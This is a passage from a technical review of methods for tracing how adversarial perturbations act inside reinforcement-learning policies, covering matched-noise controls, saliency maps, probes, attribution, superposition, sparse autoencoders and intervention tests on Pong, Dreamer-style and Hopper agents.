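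Korkmaz also compared the spectrum of each altered frame with that of the original and found that each operation affects a different band. C&W added high-frequency energy, while compression removed it. This comparison can hide a geometric change, because shifting a picture moves its waves but leaves their amplitudes the same, apart from effects at the edges. A spectrum of the difference between the two frames would show the change directly.

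The results for adversarially trained policies partly fit the earlier finding that their minimal perturbations use lower frequencies. Raising every pixel's brightness by the same amount is the lowest-frequency change possible. Increases of 3.1 to 20 grey levels made the adversarially trained policy lose nearly all its performance but barely affected the ordinary policy. These increases exceed the one grey level covered by the adversarial training, but this can't explain why the ordinary policy performed better.

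Blur removes fine detail, so a policy that relies less on fine detail should resist it. In BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.003 on the policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method, compared with 0.983 on the ordinary policy. But its impact was 0.985 on a policy trained with Radial, another adversarial method, and in Pong it was 0.805 even on the policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. Adversarial training doesn't have one consistent effect on which frequencies a policy uses, so the experimenter has to measure them for each policy.

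## Tracing the perturbation inside the policy network

The image of a perturbation shows which pixels changed, but not what those changes do inside the policy. A faint texture spread over a Pong frame could shift the network's internal estimate of the ball's position, or it could change the action scores directly and leave that estimate intact. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to examine the hidden layers between the pixels and the action.

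### Comparing hidden activity at equal size

The experimenter takes a recorded frame, makes one copy with the attack and one with matched noise, and runs the policy on all three versions. If the policy has a memory, each run should start from the same memory state. For a layer with activity h(s), a simple summary is how much further the attack δ moves it than noise r of the same size:

‖h(s + δ) − h(s)‖₂ / ‖h(s + r) − h(s)‖₂

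Geometry alone usually makes this ratio greater than 1. If the layer is linear with random weights and the attack targets one weighted sum of its units, the ratio is about √(d/m) for d inputs and m units. For a stack of four 84 × 84 frames and a layer of 512 units, the ratio is about 7. An untrained network is again the baseline.

Because the attack moves the layer further than noise of equal size, comparing the two can't show whether any equally large internal disturbance would change the same hidden features. A useful extra condition is noise strong enough to move the layer as far as the attack does. If this stronger noise changes the same features, the attack is only a more efficient way to cause a general disturbance.

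### Saliency maps and their tests

A saliency map shows how sensitive a policy's output is to each part of the frame. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents playing Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They blurred a small patch around one point and measured how far the raw action scores z moved:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(s) − z(s with a blur around (i, j))‖₂²

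Repeating this across the frame gives the map, and replacing z with the value estimate gives a second map. Blurring avoids the hard black dots of pixel-zeroing maps. Like pixel-zeroing, though, it can't reveal sensitivity to a false ball, because blurring an empty patch doesn't change it.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on a case where they knew what the map should show. They trained an agent on frames with added "hint" pixels that revealed an expert's action, and the map showed that the agent relied on these pixels.

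People usually treat saliency maps as evidence of what an agent understands, not just of what it is sensitive to. In Breakout, for example, they might take a bright area around a gap in the bricks as a sign that the agent understands tunnels, which let the ball through to bounce behind the wall. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such explanations with versions of Breakout and Amidar whose internal state they could edit. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways, but mostly it didn't. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score altered both the saliency and the reward, but the two changes were only weakly related. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

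In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to much larger policies, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They blur a random selection of image regions, record how far the action moves, and repeat this with many selections. A region's score is the average squared change in action over the selections that included it. They then calculate what share of the highest-scoring regions lies on irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the wall, and report that this share predicts how well a policy copes with new conditions.

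Every selection also blurs other regions, so a region with no influence receives the average score of all selections rather than zero. Subtracting the average score of the selections that left the region intact would remove this offset.

To study an attack, the experimenter makes one map for each version of the frame and measures the share of saliency on the ball. If this share fell under attack in most of several hundred frames but stayed the same under noise, that would be evidence of a specific effect. None of the studies above involved an attack, so none made this comparison.

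*ARB4WM*, the 2026 benchmark of agents with learned world models, includes saliency maps made under attack, for a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. The share of saliency on the target fell for all four agents. For R2-Dreamer, it fell from 3.0% to 1.8%, averaged over five attacks. But the maps cover only a single frame, and there is no map for random noise.

A saliency map that centres on the right object evidently doesn't guarantee a robust policy. On clean input, the four agents' shares of saliency on the target were in reverse order of their overall robustness, from Dreamer-Pro, the least robust, with the largest share, to R2-Dreamer, the most robust, with the smallest. With only four agents and one frame, this is weak evidence of a general trend.

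### Attribution to hidden features

Attribution divides a change in the output among the hidden units that caused it. Let z be the wrong action's lead over the original action, and let Δhᵢ be the change in hidden unit i under attack. If the layer carries everything that reaches the output, then

Δz = Σᵢ Δhᵢ · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of z with respect to unit i, averaged along a straight line from the clean activity to the attacked activity. This method, integrated gradients, accounts for the whole change in z. The experimenter repeats the calculation for matched noise and checks whether the attack works through the same few units in many frames.

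A hidden feature can change a lot without contributing much to the wrong action. Suppose one unit changes by 5 and has an average gradient of 0.01, while another changes by 0.5 and has an average gradient of 2. The first contributes 0.05 to the wrong action's lead and the second contributes 1. Ranking units by how much they change would put the first above the second, even though it contributes less. The first unit's change is mostly a by-product of the attack and isn't needed to produce the wrong action.

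In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used attribution to study an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They grouped the channels of a convolutional layer into a few features and traced the value estimate back to them. Some features responded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check this interpretation, they edited the network to make it blind to buzzsaws, and the agent then died more often from hitting them.

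The CoinRun study also found that agents trained on only a few levels had less interpretable features. This may matter for Atari policies, which see the same few screens throughout training. If their hidden features have no simple meaning, a numerically correct attribution may still explain nothing to a person. The study didn't include adversarial perturbations or matched noise. The natural extension would be to check whether an attack suppresses the agent's buzzsaw feature when a buzzsaw is present, or activates it when there is none.

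Attribution uses gradients along the straight line from clean to attacked activity, and these may be misleading where the line passes through combinations of activity that no real frame produces. If two units carry the same information, the method may also split the credit between them based on small details of the weights.

### Probes for the ball's position

A linear probe is a simple model that reads a known quantity from hidden activity. For the height of the Pong ball, it is

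ŷ = w · h(s) + b

The experimenter takes the true height from the simulator and fits w and b to clean frames, leaving the policy unchanged. There have to be many more frames than hidden units, or the probe could fit almost any labels. The test frames should come from separate episodes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

An accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Even an untrained network preserves much of what is in the pixels, so a probe may find the ball in its activations too. In their work on robot policies, Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize probing because a network can contain information it never uses.

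Comparing the probe's output under attack with its output under matched noise gives stronger evidence. Suppose the ball is 10 pixels above the centre of the paddle, and the probe's typical error is 2 pixels. The attack shifts the decoded position down by 20 pixels, to below the paddle, and the agent moves the paddle down. Matched noise shifts the decoded position by 1 pixel, and the agent still moves the paddle up. If this happens in most frames, the attack has probably changed the policy's estimate of the ball's position rather than just disturbing the network. The direction of the shift matters as much as its size, because the new action should be the right one for the decoded position.

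Other combinations point elsewhere:

| Decoded ball under attack | Paddle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the other side of the paddle | Follows the decoded ball | The attack may work through the ball's position |
| Stays in place | Moves the wrong way | The attack works through something else, or the probe and the policy read the position differently |
| Moves to the other side of the paddle | Follows the real ball | The policy doesn't use what the probe reads, or has another source |

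Even the first combination could be misleading. In Pong, the right action depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle, so a probe in a late layer may partly decode the action the policy is about to take. Anything that pushes the policy toward "down" would then also lower the decoded ball position, as a by-product of the changed action.

One check is to fit the probe to an earlier layer, before the network has computed an action. Another is to increase the random noise until it also changes some actions, then look only at the frames where it does. If the decoded ball position shifts as far in those frames as it does under the adversarial perturbation, the shift probably reflects the change in action.

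A simpler probe, which distinguishes attacked activity from clean activity, also needs a noise condition. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden activity of three robot policies built on video generators when given clean camera images and images with Gaussian noise. They first reduced the activity to three dimensions, because a linear classifier can separate any two groups if there are far fewer samples than dimensions. Clean and noisy activity separated clearly on some tasks in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but barely separated in LingBot-VA.

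Ordinary noise can leave a clear linear trace in a policy, so a classifier that detects an attack may only be detecting that the image is unusual. Hong and colleagues studied noise alongside changes in the camera and the gripper, but didn't compare it with an attack. An experimenter could use their method to make that comparison by training the classifier to separate attacked frames from noisy frames rather than from clean ones.

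### Superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activity, whether or not it helps to predict the right action. Probes and attribution work best when each feature is represented separately. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, may make that rare.

Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and the layer's activity is the sum of all aᵢvᵢ. Reading out feature j then gives

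vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The sum is interference from the other features. There are more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and some interference is unavoidable. On ordinary inputs it stays small because only a few features are active at once.

An attacker can change many features together. Suppose 100 features each overlap by 0.05 with the feature for "ball below the paddle". If the attacker changes each of the 100 by 0.2 in the direction that raises the ball feature's readout, that readout rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. The network might then respond as if the ball were below the paddle, even though all 100 features could be about something else, such as the score display. The same changes with random signs would typically shift the readout by only 0.1.

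Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in 2025, tested this idea on a task where they could calculate the right answer after any perturbation. Each input contains a group of numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network squeezes the input into m dimensions and then computes k class scores. To raise the score of class t above that of class s, the best perturbation under a Euclidean budget is

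δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ contains the weights that compress the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes.

Their example shows that the arrangement of the class directions matters, as well as the number of dimensions. In a two-dimensional layer, suppose classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has direction (1, 1)/√2, the push doesn't affect it, and the best attack leaves the inputs for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 has direction (1, −1)/√2, the best attack also lowers the inputs for class 3, even though those inputs carry no information about whether class 1 or class 2 is correct.

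PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows that gradient whether or not features overlap.

The experiments that vary the amount of superposition are more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Accuracy under attack was only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so the larger number of classes can't explain the difference.

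### From toy models to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, using the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. With a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted much of how an attack changed the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

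But the wider layer hardly made the classifier more robust. Average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Overlap in the last layer therefore affected what the attack did but did not determine whether it succeeded. Earlier layers may have had superposition, or the attack may have exploited a different weakness. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

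*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also began with a toy model, which stores up to 100 features in 20 hidden units. When the features were made rarer, the model packed more of them in and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the packing. The paper then examined ResNet18, an image classifier, where nobody can measure or adjust superposition directly. It measured how well a second network could rebuild the classifier's activity from a few active features at a time. This worked better for adversarially trained versions, which the paper interprets as a sign of less superposition. Another possible reason is that adversarially trained networks ignore fine detail, so there is less to rebuild.

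Neither study tested a reinforcement learning policy. The output-layer version of the argument doesn't transfer easily, because an Atari network typically has hundreds of units in its last hidden layer and at most 18 actions, so each action can have its own direction. Superposition could still matter among the features the policy computes before choosing an action, such as the positions of objects.

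Interference differs from each of the three explanations that the noise and transfer tests are meant to separate. An attack that exploits it doesn't act like noise, since random changes to many features mostly cancel out. The patterns it adds can be irrelevant to the right action and do harm only because of the directions in which the network represents them, so the attack doesn't have to reverse a predictive feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the decision.

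The weakness may be specific to one network or shared across networks. In the toy task, attacks transferred between networks trained from different seeds only 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, because each network arranged its features differently. When the classes had a fixed pattern of appearing together, the networks arranged their features alike, and 98% of attacks transferred. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show whether an attack exploits interference or a predictive feature. An experimenter could instead check whether the patterns the attack adds help predict the right action on clean frames. If they don't but the attack still transfers, interference is a plausible explanation.

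### Sparse autoencoders

If features share units, looking at one unit at a time mixes them together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by describing each activity vector with a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ),  ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The experimenter trains the sparse autoencoder on the policy network's activations from clean frames, so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to the original activations h. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps most entries of the feature vector f at zero. The experimenter can guess what a feature responds to from the frames that activate it most strongly, then compare which features are active on clean, noisy and attacked versions of new frames. The best evidence of structured signal would be a feature with a clear meaning, such as "ball near the bottom", that the attack activates in many frames but random noise does not.

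A dictionary trained on clean frames may describe attacked ones badly. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in exploratory work on CLIP, a large image network, using images that it classified correctly until an attack fooled it. Random noise left accuracy at 98%. They replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In three of the four layers they tested, accuracy under attack stayed at 2% or below, so the reconstruction kept what made the attack work. In the last layer, accuracy under attack rose to 11%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 86%.

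The equivalent check for a policy is whether the agent still takes the wrong action when the reconstruction replaces the real activity. If the action goes back to normal, the dictionary has missed the part of the attack that causes the wrong action, and its list of changed features can't explain the failure.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* counted active features in ResNet18. In the network's last main stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, images altered by FGSM 128, and images altered by PGD 351. The PGD increase fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features. But the comparison did not include random noise, and a dictionary might use more features for any unfamiliar activity. The count also depends heavily on the attack, since FGSM barely changed it.

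### When most of the active features change

Ladner and Althoff (2026) reported in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that an attack can almost completely change which features are most active in a language model. They identified features using sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate one of the model's layers. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after an attack, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

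For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27 (about 8 or 9 shared features out of 20) when the attack used variants of a sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap fell to 0.05 (about 2 features) when another language model freely reworded the sentence. Overlap was higher for other dictionaries. For Gemma 2 2B's sparse autoencoder, the figures were 0.62 (about 15 features) and 0.33 (about 10 features).

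Ladner and Althoff's search was more powerful than rewording alone. They recorded a layer's activity for the variants of each sentence, took the range of every coordinate, and searched the resulting box for the point that changed the most features. This point doesn't have to match any real sentence, and the attack targeted the features rather than the model's output. They didn't include a random-noise condition, such as random points in the same box, which would show how many features change without any search.

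Some of the instability probably comes from the language model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, so its internal activity may really have changed. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder to stay accurate throughout the box. This cut the proven limit on its reconstruction error by about 90%, but they could still guarantee survival under any attack for only 2 or 3 of the 20 features.

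A completely different list of features isn't necessarily evidence of a different decision, because a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged might change the list just as much. A useful control is therefore an attack of the same size that changes as many features as possible while keeping the action the same. Features that change only when the action does are better candidates for the cause of the new action.

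### Attacking the policy, the value and the dynamics separately

*ARB4WM* attacks internal quantities directly, instead of attacking the action and then searching for internal changes. Its agents belong to the same family as DreamerV3. They use a latent state, a compact internal summary that carries memory from frame to frame, to choose their actions. Another part of the network uses the same state to estimate the value. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, so the agent can practise on imagined futures during training.

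The benchmark has five attack objectives and a random-noise condition, on ten robot-arm tasks and ten other control tasks. Performance here is the average score over a range of l∞ budgets, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. These are the results for R2-Dreamer, which scored 0.98 and 0.93 without any perturbation:

| What the perturbation maximises | Robot arm | Other control tasks |
|---|---|---|
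| Nothing (random noise) | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Change in the action distribution | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| Uncertainty of the action distribution | 0.468 | 0.381 |
| Fall in the estimated value | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| Distance of the latent state from its clean counterpart | 0.597 | 0.391 |
| Mismatch between the latent state and the dynamics model's prediction | 0.651 | 0.421 |

Even the weakest attack reduced this agent's performance about three times as much as noise did on the robot-arm tasks, and more than four times as much on the others. The benchmark's averages include the noise result, which makes the agents look more robust to attack than they are. Without it, R2-Dreamer's average on the robot-arm tasks falls from 0.612 to 0.560.

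Across four agents and 20 tasks, the value attack was the most harmful in 32 of 80 cases and the uncertainty attack in 28. *ARB4WM* concludes that corrupting value estimates can destabilise behaviour. But these agents use value estimates in training, not to choose actions, and the attacks came after training, so the lower estimates can't have caused the wrong actions. The perturbation must have caused them through the latent state, which is an input to both the value estimate and the action.

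The same caution applies to the other objectives, because every perturbation enters through the same image and can affect everything the network computes from it. Measuring all five quantities under all five attacks, and under noise, would show how much the attacks differ inside the network.

The ranking may also reflect how easy each objective is to optimise. The action-change and latent-distance attacks can start from a zero gradient, as the maximal action difference attack does. However, randomness in the latent state or drift from earlier attacked frames may give them a nonzero gradient.

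*ARB4WM* also varied the timing of the attack on four of the control tasks. R2-Dreamer scored 0.540 when the latent-distance attack altered every frame and 0.953 when it altered every fourth frame. Noise on every fourth frame gave almost the same score, 0.954. The three clean frames between altered ones were evidently enough to correct the latent state.

Attacking only the first half of an episode did more harm than attacking only the second half, with scores of 0.720 and 0.776 respectively. *ARB4WM* attributes this to errors that stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops. The robot's physical state could be responsible instead, since a walker that has fallen over needs time to get up even if its memory is perfect. An experimenter could test the two explanations by restoring clean activations when the attack stops, so that the agent has the memory it would have formed from the same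 events without the perturbation.

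## Testing whether the policy relies on the disrupted feature

Probes and attribution can suggest that an attack works by shifting the policy's estimate of the ball's position, but the shift could be a by-product that doesn't affect the agent's actions. To find out, the experimenter has to remove the estimate, alter it or restore its original value, and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

### Removing or freezing the feature

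The experimenter removes the suspected feature from the observations and runs the agent with and without the attack. The experimenter should reuse the earlier attack, because a newly computed one might harm the agent in a different way.

| Clean return without the feature | Same attack without the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Does little further harm | The policy uses the feature, and the attack works through it |
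| Falls | Still does harm | The policy uses the feature, but the attack works through something else |
| Stays the same | Does no harm | The attack works through an input that the policy doesn't need |
| Stays the same | Still does harm | The attack doesn't need the feature, and the policy either ignores it or has a second source |

If removal alone brings a Pong agent down to −21, the attack can't lower the score further, and the first two rows look the same. In that case the experimenter should count changed actions instead.

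Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, ran a removal test on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The runner observes its own joints and the positions of the blocker's joints. The attacker can't edit these observations, but it can change them by moving the blocker. They trained a blocker against a fixed runner for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training. The blocker learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games.

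A blocker can also win by physically getting in the way. To separate the two effects, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner, whose reading of the blocker's position stayed fixed at a typical starting value. These are the blockers' win rates over 1,000 games:

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

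The mask made the runner lose many more games against the normal blocker, so the runner had been making good use of the blocker's position. But the same mask made the runner almost unbeatable against the adversarial blocker. These results match the first row of the table above.

The mask covers all of the blocker's joints, so it shows which inputs carry the attack, but not which pattern within those inputs matters. The runner's network might respond erratically to any body position that was absent from its training. To test this, Gleave and colleagues tried a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games. The random blocker pushed the activity inside the runners' networks nearly as far from normal as the adversary did, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses. In a penalty shoot-out game, however, random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the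 time, so unfamiliarity could explain much of the harm there.

Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner against a mixture of normal and adversarial blockers. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. They suggest that the original runner used features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate. The retrained runner's worse results against the normal blocker are expected under the predictive-feature explanation, though a single retrained runner could also have become worse by chance.

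### The ball or the opponent's paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree. In Pong, one tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which one would expect a good policy to follow. The researchers noticed that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%, because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a small delay.

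Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary convolutional agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this dependence because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the researchers trained new decision-tree agents without any information about the opponent, these agents played well in both versions of the game. The ball is therefore enough to play Pong, even though the first agents had come to depend on the opponent's paddle.

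A frame without an opponent is unfamiliar, which could have caused some of the failure. A second version of the game keeps the paddle visible but still. It belongs to *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games that grew from 50 variations to more than 224 by 2025. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe how it works. The game's source code isn't public, so they edit the emulator's memory instead. Whenever the ball moves toward the agent, they overwrite the opponent's height with its previous value. These are the average scores over the middle half of 30 episodes:

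| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent still while the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly. The 95% intervals for IMPALA's scores overlap, so it may not have got worse.

A drop like this could also mean that the modified game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore had more than 120 people each practise one of 15 games, then play both the original and a modified version. Average human scores fell in only two of the games, neither of which was Pong.

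Neither study attacked its agents, but the results affect how we should interpret an attack on a Pong policy. A perturbation around the opponent's paddle may target the policy's main source of information, even if it looks meaningless to someone who expects the policy to rely on the ball. Similarly, a probe fitted to ordinary frames to predict the ball's height may actually be using the height of the opponent's paddle. Testing the probe on frames from the modified game, where the two heights differ, would reveal this.

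### Unfamiliar inputs

In any removal test, the policy may fail because it has never seen an image like the altered one, rather than because it relies on the removed feature. Policies can be very sensitive to harmless changes they haven't seen before. When Blüml and colleagues moved the player's shields three pixels to the right in Space Invaders, a DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475. That drop is not enough to conclude that the DQN's strategy depends on the exact position of the shields.

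One control is to make the same kind of change elsewhere on the screen. In Breakout, recolouring all the blocks red left a PPO agent's score about the same (413, versus 391 in the original game), but recolouring the paddle and ball red reduced it to 4. The blocks cover far more of the screen, so the size of the altered area can't explain the difference. But Atari agents usually receive greyscale frames, so the experimenter should check that both recolourings change the grey levels by similar amounts.

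The usual version of this control masks an equal area elsewhere. Matching the area isn't enough, because a mask in the background colour makes a Pong paddle disappear but changes nothing over an empty area. The experimenter could instead hide an equal number of bright pixels in another object, such as the score display, or draw a paddle-sized bar where there is normally nothing.

Another approach is to replace the feature with a realistic value. In Pong, the experimenter can draw the opponent's paddle at the height it had in a randomly chosen frame. With a robot, they can replay a sensor's readings from another episode. Each part of the observation then looks normal, but the replaced feature doesn't match the rest. The masked runner's fixed reading is a simple version of this. The combination may still be unfamiliar, since a Pong policy rarely sees the ball at the top and the opponent at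 the bottom. It helps to report results separately for frames whose combination of positions also occurs in ordinary play.

The experimenter could also train a policy with random patches of the screen hidden, so that it is used to masks. However, such a policy may learn to draw on several sources of information, and the test results would then apply to the new policy rather than the one the attack defeated.

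### Moving the real object

Removing the ball's position can show that a policy needs it, but not that an attack makes the ball appear to be somewhere else. To test that, the experimenter can move the real ball and see whether the policy acts as it did under attack.

Suppose a probe suggests that the attack shifts the apparent ball down by 20 pixels. The experimenter edits the emulator's memory to put the ball 20 pixels lower, in all four frames of the stack so that its speed stays the same, and gives the unperturbed picture to the policy. The result is a match rate:

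match = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ a(sᵢ with the ball moved) = a(sᵢ + δᵢ) ]

Here a is the policy's preferred action, and N is the number of frames in which the attack changes it. The test compares actions rather than returns because moving the real ball changes the game itself.

Pong has only three distinct moves, and the attack has already ruled out one of them, so choosing at random between the other two would match the attacked action half the time. The experimenter should therefore also test moving the ball 20 pixels up and moving the opponent's paddle 20 pixels down. If 85% of actions match when the ball moves down but only 30% when it moves up, the policy is probably responding to a false ball position. If moving the paddle gives the better match, the attack more likely works through the paddle.

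The two shifts should also cancel. If the attack makes the ball look 20 pixels too low, moving the real ball up by 20 pixels and adding the same perturbation should restore the original action. This test can fail even when the explanation is right, because the perturbation may have a different effect on the new frame. The probe can show whether the perturbation still shifts the ball's apparent position by the same amount.

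### Restoring one internal value

The equivalent test inside the network restores a single feature to its clean value during an attacked run. For the same true state, let h_c be a layer's activity with the clean observation and h_a its activity under attack. Let v be a vector of length 1 that represents the suspected feature. The attack has moved the activity along v, and undoing this takes a step of size

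c = v · (h_c − h_a)

The experimenter replaces h_a with h_a + cv and lets the rest of the network run. If m(h) is the original action's lead over the action taken under attack, then

recovered share = [ m(h_a + cv) − m(h_a) ] / [ m(h_c) − m(h_a) ]

For example, if the lead is 2 on the clean frame, −1 under attack and 1.4 after the repair, restoring the feature recovers 80% of the lost lead and puts the original action ahead again.

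The control takes a step of the same size c along a random direction u. Restoring the clean value along u isn't enough, because that would move the activity much less. In a layer of 512 units, the projection of h_c − h_a onto a random direction is typically only about 4% as long as h_c − h_a itself.

A random direction is a weak control, even when the steps are the same size. If the rest of the network is linear, the best direction in 512 dimensions changes the lead about 23 times as much as a typical random one, so v could outperform random directions just by pointing partly toward the original action. A stricter control is to take steps of the same size along directions for other known features, such as the height of the agent's own paddle.

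The experimenter also has to choose v before looking at the attack. In the last hidden layer, the direction in which the two actions' output weights differ recovers 100% of the lead whatever caused the error. A direction that a probe found in an earlier layer on clean frames avoids this circularity.

The reverse test inserts the attacked value into a clean run by replacing h_c with h_c − cv. If this produces the wrong action, and restoring the feature in an attacked run corrects it, the feature accounts for most of the attack's effect. If only restoring the feature works, the attack probably needs several features together. The experimenter can then restore the feature at every step of attacked episodes and calculate what fraction of the lost return this recovers.

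### Offsets on Hopper's sensors

A robot's observations are easier to intervene on than pixels because each input has a name. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested a PPO policy on Hopper by adding a constant to one of its 11 inputs at a time. The clean return was 3,547.9. Each entry below is a mean over 20 episodes.

| Input | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
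| Height | 3,282.5 | 2,169.2 | 1,501.0 | 1,093.8 |
| Torso angle | 3,580.5 | 3,575.7 | 3,468.9 | 3,583.8 |
| Thigh angle | 3,486.3 | 3,440.7 | 2,918.6 | 2,172.6 |
| Leg angle | 3,497.9 | 3,540.5 | 3,153.6 | 3,098.3 |
| Foot angle | 3,499.9 | 3,294.4 | 2,632.2 | 2,539.1 |
| Forward velocity | 3,490.9 | 3,245.6 | 3,217.5 | 2,399.4 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,435.4 | 3,035.1 | 1,967.7 | 994.7 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,475.6 | 3,395.5 | 1,627.0 | 414.6 |
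| Thigh angular velocity | 3,579.6 | 3,484.2 | 3,373.2 | 2,895.7 |
| Leg angular velocity | 3,561.0 | 3,472.8 | 3,342.9 | 2,896.6 |
| Foot angular velocity | 3,580.4 | 2,966.1 | 2,523.7 | 1,744.4 |

An offset of 0.4 cut the policy's return by 88% when applied to the torso's angular velocity, by 69% when applied to the height, and not at all when applied to the torso angle. This order depends on the size of the offset. Up to 0.3, the policy is most sensitive to height, and an offset of 0.2 in the torso's angular velocity does little harm. Testing only one offset size could therefore identify the wrong variable.

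The policy may still use torso angle despite this result. A constant offset leaves all the changes in the reading intact, and a policy that responds to those changes could still perform well. Freezing the reading at a typical value, or replaying readings from another episode, would remove that information too. The test also used only positive offsets, and the policy may react differently to negative ones.

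To connect this with an attack, the experimenter could let a learned attacker perturb all 11 inputs but give the policy the true value of one of them. If the attack works mainly through torso angular velocity, correcting that input should restore much of the return, while correcting torso angle should restore little. Applying the attacker's change to one input alone would test whether that change is enough to cause the damage.

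### A separate budget for each variable

A uniform l∞ budget lets every input change by the same amount, but the Hopper policy tolerates an error of 0.4 in one input and loses over a third of its return with an error of 0.2 in another. If the inputs are in physical units, the size of the change also depends on the unit, since 0.4 means 40 centimetres for the height but 23 degrees for an angle.

Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a separate budget rᵢ(s) for each input i in each state s. They look for the largest budgets for which the worst attack costs at most β in discounted return. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximate the cost of perturbing a state by

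Σᵢ [ |gᵢ(s)| rᵢ + ½ Mᵢ(s) rᵢ² ]

The number gᵢ measures how quickly the chosen actions get worse as input i changes, and Mᵢ is an upper limit on how sharply that effect curves. The average cost over the states of clean play has to stay below (1 − γ)β. The solution is

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

where β determines the constant κ. With κ = 0.9, for example, an input with |g| = 0.1 and M = 2 gets a budget of 0.4, while one with |g| = 0.5 and M = 8 gets 0.05. The same input can have a large budget while the robot is stable and a small one when it is about to fall.

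M also includes a penalty for perturbations that change the action distribution a lot, because these take the agent into states that the average doesn't cover. On Hopper with β = 40, the ordinary PPO agents lost 21.0 with the penalty and 241.4 without it.

Uneven sensitivity also changes what to expect from random noise. For a linear score with weights wᵢ, the best perturbation beats random signs with the same budgets by a factor of

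Σᵢ rᵢ|wᵢ| / √( Σᵢ rᵢ² wᵢ² )

If all 11 inputs matter equally, a uniform budget gives a ratio of 3.3. If only three matter, the ratio falls to 1.7, because perturbing the other eight has no effect. Giving the sensitive inputs smaller budgets can raise the ratio back toward 3.3 without changing the policy. The experimenter therefore has to draw the noise from the same budgets as the attack and calculate the expected ratio for those budgets.

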